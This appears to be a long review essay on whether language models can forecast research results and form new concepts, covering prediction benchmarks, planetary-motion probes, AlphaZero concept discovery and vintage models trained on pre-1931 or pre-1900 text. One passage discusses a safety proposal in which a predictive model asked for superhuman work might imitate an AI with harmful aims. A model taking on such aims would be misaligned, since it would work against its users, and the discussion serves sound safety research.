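The model had learned almost all the individual facts, so it failed mostly at combining them. Writing out the intermediate step made the task easier because it split a question no expert could answer into two questions that could each be answered by someone. The model was tiny by current standards, so its scores are a poor guide to what today's systems can do, but the experiment does show that a model can learn all the facts an answer requires and still fail to produce it.

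All three mechanisms need the pieces to be somewhere in the data. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would find an ability that none of its sources had.

### Predicting the results of new research

Predicting research results is a more realistic test, because somebody eventually runs the experiment. The main danger is leakage, where the model has already been exposed to the result through its training data or hints in the question.

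*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, reports a well-known early test in neuroscience. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test worked. A language model altered the results in published abstracts but left the background and methods unchanged, and the task was to pick the original. Wen and colleagues consider this fairly easy, since even a small model could pass 80 per cent with some extra training. The wording may also have hinted at which abstract was the original, because the other was a language model's edit of it.

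Wen and colleagues set a harder task, predicting which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of standard tests. The ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training. They trained GPT-4.1, whose original training data ended in June 2024, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers.

They took several precautions against leakage:

- At least one idea in each test pair was published after the model's data ended.
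- The search covered only papers from before that date.
- The descriptions left out all results.
- A prediction counted only if the model gave the same answer with the two ideas in reverse order.

Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs from their own specialities, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right for 48.9 per cent of pairs, about the same as chance, while the system was right for 64.4 per cent. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human score to 60 per cent.

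The researchers agreed with their majority 75 per cent of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69 per cent of the time, so the researchers probably had little shared knowledge for a vote to bring out.

The system was right on 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585 pairs. On 33 pairs built from ideas that had never appeared online, it was right on 21, or 63.6 per cent. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, and there was no human comparison on those pairs. The result is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence about the system's accuracy on new ideas.

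More recent models need no special training to do fairly well on a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. Running the changes produced new results, which they compared with five models' predictions. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82 per cent of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. That share varied widely between tasks, with 94 per cent on one and 39 per cent on another. All the models underestimated large effects. The study had no human forecasts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would have done worse.

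Results from social science also look good. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. They were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right, and Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that models exaggerate effects in this field.

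Predicting results in natural science has been harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers that appeared after March 2025. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20. The best models were slightly ahead, but the experts were much better at recognising which of their answers to trust. The experts were right about 80 per cent of the time on outcomes they rated as predictable without doing the experiment, and about 5 per cent of the time on those they rated as least predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time regardless of their predictability ratings.

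*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven performance on questions about scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79 per cent of the time. It was right 49 per cent of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Models newer than those in these two studies are now available and may well do better.

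#### What the models still had

These researchers withheld the answers from the models but let them use related information. In the AI research test, the system could read earlier papers on the components of a new idea and was trained on thousands of past comparisons between ideas. Without that training, GPT-4.1 did little better than chance. An older model, GPT-3.5, reached only 53.7 per cent after the same training, which Wen and colleagues attribute partly to its knowledge of AI research ending in 2021. In the survey experiments, GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of text by the kind of people whose answers it was predicting.

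This is useful because most research is in fields with a long written record. A new method for training chatbots, for example, is usually a variation on older ones, so old patterns are likely to carry over. The studies give much less support to predictions about fields where nobody has run a related experiment.

### Is there a ceiling at what humans could conceivably do?

A model that outperforms the people who wrote its training text by predicting what people would write can perhaps still only match the best people one could imagine. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss such a ceiling in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, although they propose it for safety.

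Hubinger and colleagues start from a pretrained model that predicts which text is likely to appear in a given situation. Asking it to solve a hard problem is in effect asking it to predict a document that contains the solution. If the problem is too hard for any group of people, the most likely author of such a document is another AI, possibly one with harmful aims, and the model might then predict what that AI would write. To avoid this, the researchers would word requests so that a human author is always more likely than an AI, but this limits the model to what "some conceivable human or group of humans" could do.

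Their rough upper limit is what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. The group is hypothetical, so it could combine specialists who have never met. A model at this limit would still be far more useful to science than any single expert. Genewein and colleagues set a similar but higher bar for superintelligence, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

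However, whether this argument limits prediction in general depends on what it means for a human to "produce" something. A person can produce the ammonia reading in a medical report by doing the blood test and writing down the result. A model that correctly predicts the reading before anyone has done the test produces the same words, but the doctor may not have been able to predict them. So predicting human text can yield foresight that no human has, even when a human could have written every sentence. Hubinger and colleagues accept the premise behind this, since they argue that a good predictor of text needs a model of the world as well as of the people who wrote it.

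The ceiling also applies only while the system is predicting human text. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model would still be a predictor, in their sense, after later training. If a program rewards the system for correct answers, or the system learns by self-play, it no longer matters whether a human would have given those answers.

For questions without data, the ceiling may be too high, because conceivable humans can do experiments and a model doesn't do any by predicting what they would write. Suppose someone asks a model for the paper in which ten thousand biologists, after ten years at sea, explain what a particular sperm whale coda means. The real biologists would have learned the answer from the whales. The model would have to guess their findings from what people had written before the expedition, and it could write an equally convincing paper for any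 of a dozen meanings.

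## Whether models can form concepts that humans have not supplied

A model can name the capital of a poet's country by joining two facts that people have written down. Answering some other questions requires an idea that nobody has written down. A scholar in 1620 could have combined the contents of every book in Europe without finding Newton's idea that a single force makes apples fall and keeps planets in their orbits.

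For the purposes of prediction, a concept is a quantity or a way of grouping cases that helps with many different problems. For example, people can measure an object's mass in one experiment and then use it to predict how the object will behave on a spring, in a collision or on a slope.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as poets do. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules so people can have ideas they couldn't have had before, as when mathematicians dropped one of Euclid's axioms and arrived at non-Euclidean geometry. Models that combine experts' votes or join their facts show at most combinational creativity. The dispute is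 mainly about whether models are capable of transformational creativity.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. Most experiments on this question look for the first kind. Researchers withhold a concept that people already have and check whether the system finds it. They have little choice, because it's hard to grade an answer when nobody knows the correct one.

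### The abstraction barrier

If the abstraction barrier exists, current models may owe their superhuman results entirely to speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation cannot produce consciousness, and the barrier borrows part of that argument. Step by step, it goes like this:

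1. **Concepts come from experience.** To form the concept "red", a living creature has to see many red things and filter out their differences until a common core remains.
2. **Symbols have no meaning of their own.** The same sequence of voltages in a machine could stand for a melody or for stock prices. Somebody who already has concepts must decide which.
3. **Computation only manipulates symbols.** A computer would perform the same operations whatever its symbols stood for.
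4. **So computation alone cannot create new basic concepts.** It depends on concepts that an experiencing agent formed earlier.
5. **Today's models learn mainly from human products.** People have already turned the world into words and numbers for them. The models can absorb and recombine these concepts but may be unable to add to them.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

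They are probably right, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of missing concepts. The model would also lack the evidence, since nobody had yet measured the unexplained part of Mercury's motion or experimented with electric currents. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, and they made new observations throughout that time. It would be fairer to test whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's ellipses and Galileo's falling bodies to Newton's law. Researchers can try something similar with vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

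### Impossible, or just missing from current training?

In the strong version of the barrier, no computer program could ever form a new basic concept. In the weak version, today's training doesn't lead models to form such concepts, though some other method might. The first four steps above support the strong version, but the fifth makes sense only for the weak one.

The strong version, as a claim about prediction, depends on an unusual meaning of "concept". Lerchner accepts that a program can sort unlabelled data into clusters and find the centre of each, but denies that such a centre is a concept, because it is not grounded in experience. Suppose a program sorted whale codas into groups, and the groups reliably predicted which animals would dive next. By Lerchner's definition, the program would have no concepts, but that would not make its predictions less accurate. *The Abstraction Fallacy*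 sets no limit on such predictions, and even allows for highly capable AGI, which it describes as a non-sentient tool.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces Lerchner's central claims back to earlier work, including John Searle's critique of AI. Searle asked whether a machine that behaves exactly like someone who understands really does understand. That question does not imply any limit on how well a machine can perform.

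The proposed remedy also points to two different claims. Genewein and colleagues suggest that future systems could form new concepts from raw sensor data and refine them by interacting with the world. Lerchner argues that adding sensors and robot arms would not produce experience, because the chip would still only handle numbers. If a lack of experience limited prediction, the robot would face the same limit. So the weak barrier, reliance on concepts that humans have supplied, is the one that matters for forecasting.

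There is an older argument for the strong version that doesn't mention consciousness. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody can learn a truly new basic concept. Learning one would mean testing a hypothesis about it, and the learner would already need the concept to state the hypothesis. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) replies with examples of computing systems that have only two built-in elements. In one of them, combinatory logic, the elements S and K follow these rules:

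K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

Neither S nor K alone returns its input unchanged, but the combination S K K does, because S K K x = K x (K x) = x. Longer combinations can express anything a computer can calculate. A third element might make some expressions shorter, but it would not expand what can be calculated.

A system like this doesn't need new basic elements to form new concepts. It can already express Newton's concept of force by combining the elements it has, and the same is true of whatever quantity would explain whale codas, provided a computer can calculate it. The difficulty is finding the right combination among an astronomical number of others, which takes search and evidence. This also makes Boden's distinction between exploring and transforming less sharp, because a change of rules at one level can be an ordinary move at a deeper one.

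### Theories that no error called for

Even if a learner could form the right concept, it may have no reason to look for it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity to argue this, and to object to some AI researchers' view of discovery as compression, the search for the shortest program that explains the observations. Zahavy argues that Einstein had hardly any unexplained observations to compress. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity acts on all bodies in proportion to their inertia, and Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Mercury's orbit was the one known exception, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

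A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would therefore have had almost no error to reduce. It might well have accounted for Mercury's orbit by adding a planet rather than by giving up ordinary geometry.

Zahavy's explanation uses three kinds of inference. Deduction is applying a known rule to a known case, induction is inferring a rule from many cases, and abduction is guessing at an explanation for a surprising result, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained. According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction. A current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but it couldn't have come up with those assumptions.

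This is a good argument against a learner that only fits measurements of gravity. But Einstein had a problem to work on, because Newton's gravity acted at a distance and the newer theory of electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy thinks an AI that searched the literature for contradictions could find a clash of this kind. It would still have to choose new axioms and equations, which took Einstein much trial and error. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations, rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields, and lost two years. A machine could search in a similar way if it could reject bad candidates. Zahavy proposes giving AI a world model that simulates physics consistently, which assumes that a better-designed system could make the leap to new axioms.

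In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, Felin and Sako argue more broadly that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can reason "counter to data". People can hold on to an idea that the evidence seems to rule out, then produce new evidence by experiment. Their example is Airbnb. Investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea that people would rent rooms in strangers' homes, and no data supported it. The founders thought it could work if a website helped strangers trust each other, so they built one to test the idea.

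The example shows that an idea can be right before there is any data for it. It doesn't give a method of prediction, because many founders have also ignored the evidence and failed, and a forecaster would have to tell in advance which ones would succeed. Models fitted to past deals do have a weakness, though. Felin and Sako cite evidence that investors who use data-driven tools favour start-ups that resemble earlier ones, and that these start-ups are less likely to become major successes.

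Felin and Sako's evidence that AI cannot reason about new problems is out of date. It includes puzzles that 2024 models got wrong, such as working out how many sisters a girl's brother has. Genewein and colleagues list more recent results, including an AI-built proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. No model could have copied that proof from past data. Felin and Sako also say that reasoning counter to data and running experiments "cannot be automated", but they don't show why an AI with access to a laboratory couldn't do both.

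### What networks learn from the paths of planets

Researchers can partly test whether networks form concepts on their own. Planetary motion is a good test case because the concept the network should find is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun. They used these to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million weights. It saw only the planets' positions and learned to predict the next ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

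The researchers then gave the network a little extra training on a different task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out something like this law should have needed very few examples. Vafa and colleagues supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

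They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to find out which law its predictions followed. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search found the correct law all five times from the predictions of a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

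The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass does not seem to explain the network's failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which a record of positions barely reveals because the mass hardly affects the planet's own orbit. But in the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the mass. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

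The network had probably learned a collection of shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had learned about as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

Failing a test like this doesn't prove that a system lacks the concept. Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing values badly. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training data, so their problem was recognising where to use it.

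#### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input.

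To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers searched the internal activity for known physical quantities. They scored each match with R², which is 1 when the match is perfect.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network worked roughly as Newton did, and with 100 it worked more like Kepler. A short formula helps explain the difference. If Δt is a small step in time, the next position is approximately

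2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

A network given 100 of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue it, but a network given only two has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

Both networks received only positions, yet quantities very close to forces and ellipses formed inside them. This is good evidence against any version of the barrier in which a network cannot extract useful concepts from raw data. It is a small success, though, because every sun in these simulations had the same pull, so the network never had to discover what mass does.

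People also made the choice that led to Newton's version. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs no more. If they had gone by predictive accuracy, they would have chosen the network given 100 positions. Whale researchers have no such theory for deciding how much of a recording matters or how to divide it up, and the model that predicts the next coda best may not be the one that has learned the most useful concept.

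They would also have trouble recognising the concept if a network did find it. Liu and colleagues point out that their method works only if researchers know what to look for. Other tests have the same requirement. For example, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) measures how far angular momentum drifts in a model's forecasts of an orbit. The drift is informative because physicists know that angular momentum should stay constant. Nobody knows which quantity to check for codas.

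Video models give some reason to expect more from broad training. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested whether models learn physical laws by predicting pixels when nothing in their training specifically rewards correct physics. Given two seconds of video, five of six pretrained models reproduced all three levels of behaviour in the test, including an effect that hardly appeared in training. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

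### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so it had no human chess concepts to learn from. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) asked whether it had formed concepts of its own that people could learn (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along its preferred line of play with its activity along worse alternatives. They treated a consistent difference across many positions as a candidate concept, and kept only the candidates that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. It was novel if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

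In the final test, four top grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few people, practice or chance may explain some of the improvement, but the grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero's solutions.

So a system trained without human examples can develop useful ideas that leading experts don't have, and people can learn some of them. The study provides less evidence about ideas too foreign to explain, because its first filter removed any that even another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn. In Boden's terms, the new ideas are exploratory, because the rules of chess stayed the same.

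AlphaZero also relied heavily on those rules because they defined winning, which let it learn which distinctions between positions mattered. Whale recordings come with no such measure of success, and accuracy in predicting the next sound is a poor substitute.

### Finding laws and variables in measurements

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for physical laws directly, using concepts it proposes itself. It starts without concepts such as mass or energy and works through simulated mechanics experiments with noisy measurements. For example, it can define mass by hanging a ball from a spring and recording how far the spring stretches, then use that number in other experiments. With concepts formed this way, it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

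This comes close to what the abstraction barrier is said to stop current models from doing. The program stored a new quantity, used it in other settings and built further ideas on it, much as physicists did. But people chose experiments simple enough to reveal the laws, specified which objects were balls and which were springs, and gave the program a mathematical language suited to mechanics. Seventeenth-century scientists had to work out much of this for themselves.

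The same trade-off appears in work with neural networks. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits after its designers built his laws of motion into it. In a field that nobody understands, people would have to guess which assumptions to build in.

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues gave their program only video. It learned to predict the next frames, then estimated the smallest number of variables needed to describe the state of whatever was moving. For a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), it estimated about 4.7. Physicists use four: two angles and two speeds of rotation.

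The researchers then tried the program on systems for which they didn't know the right answer. It found eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for the flames in a fireplace. These may be real discoveries about what matters in each system, but the program didn't show what the variables represent. Even for the pendulum, the researchers could match only two of the four variables to the angles of the arms, and only loosely. To learn what the lava lamp's eight variables represent, somebody would probably have to turn the heat up or down and see which ones change.

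## Tests with models trained only on old texts

Nobody can grade the program that found eight variables in a lava lamp, because nobody knows the right answer. One alternative is to pick a discovery people have already made and test whether a model trained without any account of it can make it too. Current models have been trained on thousands of accounts of relativity and evolution, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that prompting a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it knows. Retraining a modern model on period prose improves its style, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that readers could still tell its output from authentic period writing.

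Researchers train vintage models from scratch on old text. The name comes from Owain Evans, who proposes two main scientific uses for them in *Vintage Large Language Models*, forecasting and invention. For forecasting, a model trained on text up to 2019 could receive evidence from the first year of the pandemic as it emerged, predict the next six months, and be scored against what happened. For invention, a model trained on text up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing, and one trained on text up to 1600 could try to work out Newton's laws or probability theory. Evans sees history as a third source of right answers for training and testing AI, besides human raters and rules that a computer can check.

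Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he suggested training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He considered this a true test of AGI. He thought systems at the time would fail it and that one able to pass was still a few years away.

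The 1911 cutoff makes this test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and his first, mistaken figure for the bending of starlight, which already relied on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A model trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would start with the central idea of general relativity and would have to find the equations. With a 1904 cutoff, it would have to find the idea as well. Either way, it would need to read German, the language Einstein published in.

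### A model with a 1930 library

The best-known vintage model so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. They mention Hassabis's question but have not yet tried it on talkie.

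They did make a first attempt at measuring foresight, inspired by Calcifer Computing's work on what it calls temporal language models. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and calculated how surprising talkie found each one. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ p / n

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole description and n is its length in bytes. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. If a description of 100 characters scores 1.2 bits per byte, its total surprise is 120 bits. At 1.3 bits per byte the total is 130, which makes the description 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times, less probable.

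Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is good evidence that talkie knows much less about those decades, but it is little evidence of whether talkie could have foreseen their events. A sentence about John Glenn orbiting the Earth in 1962 contains a name and several phrases that would seem odd to a reader in 1930, even one who fully expected space travel. A better test of foresight would pair a sentence about each event with a similarly worded false one (India becomes independent in 1947, or India remains a British colony) and check which the model rates as more probable.

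*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) tested what such curves measure by comparing two small models trained on Classical Chinese. Both had the same training text, but one also had 34 million characters of later material, mostly court records from the 1820s onwards. Liu then calculated each model's surprise scores on histories that were in neither training set. The scores differed by no more than 2 per cent in any decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, and a larger gap appeared in the 1820s, where the added records begin. So the curve mostly shows which sources a model was trained on.

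People have also asked talkie about the future. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* mentions a user's test in which talkie predicted another world war in 1936, flying machines in everyday use, and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. The war forecast was three years early, but we can't tell how much skill it shows without knowing how many other forecasts talkie made. Some text about the Second World War also got into talkie's training data, which may have helped.

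### Python for a reader from 1930

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They gave each model a few example programs, then 100 attempts at each new problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed.

The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the programs the model had been given. One problem included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model had to write the decoder, and did so by copying the program and changing a plus to a minus.

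Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies the example with random errors could also produce the right answer by chance in 100 attempts. The slow but steady rise in scores as the models got bigger is better evidence.

The Python test is probably the cleanest of the vintage tests. Text from 1950 that slipped into the training data would not help a model write Python, and a computer runs the programs, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is roughly right. The test differs slightly from prediction without data, because the prompt contains examples. The models had to learn from a handful of cases in a field that did not exist when their training texts were written, and so far they can do this only a little.

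To measure how much training on old text hurt talkie's performance, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from badly scanned text. All of talkie's training text began on paper, and older text-recognition software turns a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into something close to gibberish. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human-typed versions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that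 it tends to insert modern facts.

### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made a more direct attempt at rediscovery. Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), drawing on a report in Nature.

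One of the prompts dealt with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but gives none of them more energy, while light of a higher frequency does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, which gives the law

maximum energy of an electron = hf − W

where f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of packets.

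It's hard to know how much credit this answer deserves. The physicist George Stokes suggested in the late 1890s that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses, so the model may have been repeating something from its training texts. The reported answer also lacks the relation between energy and frequency, which allowed Einstein to make predictions. In 1902, Philipp Lenard's measurements showed that brightness does not affect the electrons' energy, so a model with a cutoff of 1900 could only learn this from its prompt.

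For relativity, the prompts included Einstein's elevator. Someone in a closed elevator can't tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and took eight years to turn it into a theory. A model that answers that gravity resembles acceleration has mostly restated the question. Zahavy doubts that a model could come up with Einstein's assumptions, and a prompt that contains the elevator supplies the most important one.

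Zhang reports that the model failed in most cases and tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics books without following the physics. This is weak evidence against rediscovery because the model was so small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model, under the name GPT-1900, with talkie, the paper's own TypewriterLM and some modern models.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Could describe events before cutoff | Could describe events after cutoff | Harder school science questions |
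|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | not tested | 51.6% |

The science questions are multiple choice, nearly all with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. GPT-1900 did no better than that. (The science scores are for the basic models, and the event scores are for versions trained to answer questions.)

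The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vintage models because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, on everyday common sense, in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32 to 36 per cent and that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54. Still, if a model can only guess at school science, its failure to invent relativity is weak evidence about the limits of AI.

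### How later knowledge gets in

These tests provide little evidence when a weak model fails, or when a model succeeds after training on text that contained the answer. Keeping such text out of the training data is surprisingly hard. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text with a program that detects anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

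If even one part in 10,000 of talkie's training text were too recent, that would be 26 million tokens, or well over a hundred books. A model might not learn much from one passing mention of curved space, but a few physics textbooks could be enough to invalidate a test of rediscovery.

Later text can leak into the training data when documents are misdated. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalogue had dated by the year of their first volume. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes.

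Classical Chinese books are harder to date, because the open collections give no publication dates. For a first model whose training texts were supposed to stop at 1840, Liu used a common shortcut and dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The shortcut put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. It also left out nearly everything written after 1644. Liu then had a modern language model re-date the books and removed the suspicious passages. A later check with different search terms still found at least four books that were probably too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

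Testing the finished model doesn't reliably reveal such leaks. None of Liu's tests would have detected what remained in the repaired collection. Luo and colleagues report low leakage rates, under 1 per cent of later events, but their test could also miss leaks. Talkie could describe only about half of the earlier events, even though texts about them were allowed in its training data, so a model can easily fail a quiz on text it was trained on. A history quiz also wouldn't show whether text about physics had leaked into the training data.

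Models trained on old texts can also pick up modern knowledge and style from modern AI. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions, often using a modern model. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this affects its behaviour. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided most of the problem by building every answer from an old passage, using only the words in that passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Their models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, so the stricter method seems workable.

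The marking is also subject to hindsight, because Hla used a modern model, trained on later physics, as the judge. It may interpret "independent pulses" as a step towards the photon, when a physicist in 1899 would have thought of Stokes. Human judges today have the same problem.

Evans mentions one kind of leakage that no filter can remove. People preserve and digitise what later generations care about, which he calls a "shadow of the future" on old records. A collection of physics papers from before 1911 may be correctly dated and still overrepresent the ideas that turned out to be correct, because libraries lost or never scanned many of the others. A model trained on it would get a hint that Einstein's contemporaries didn't have.

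### Hiding the subject instead of the answer

A vintage model has to be weak, at least for now, because there is so little old text. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha took the opposite approach and gave a strong modern model a disguised version of a famous problem, the one Kepler solved when he found ellipses in Tycho Brahe's data. Panchekha simulated two planets with orbits similar to those of Earth and Mars, then recorded where the sun, the second planet and a pole star would appear in the sky over 30 years. This gave about 15,000 observations, roughly ten times as precise as Brahe's. Panchekha removed the labels, told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked for the simple, almost geometrical rule behind them.

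In 67 minutes, the model found the important periods in the data, including the second planet's orbital period, and found that a combination of two circles fitted fairly well. This amounts to Copernicus's picture, in which the planets move in circles around the sun. The model never reached elliptical orbits. Panchekha then gave it the correct answer, presented as a friend's claim, and after another 41 minutes the model concluded that the data supported that answer better than its own description.

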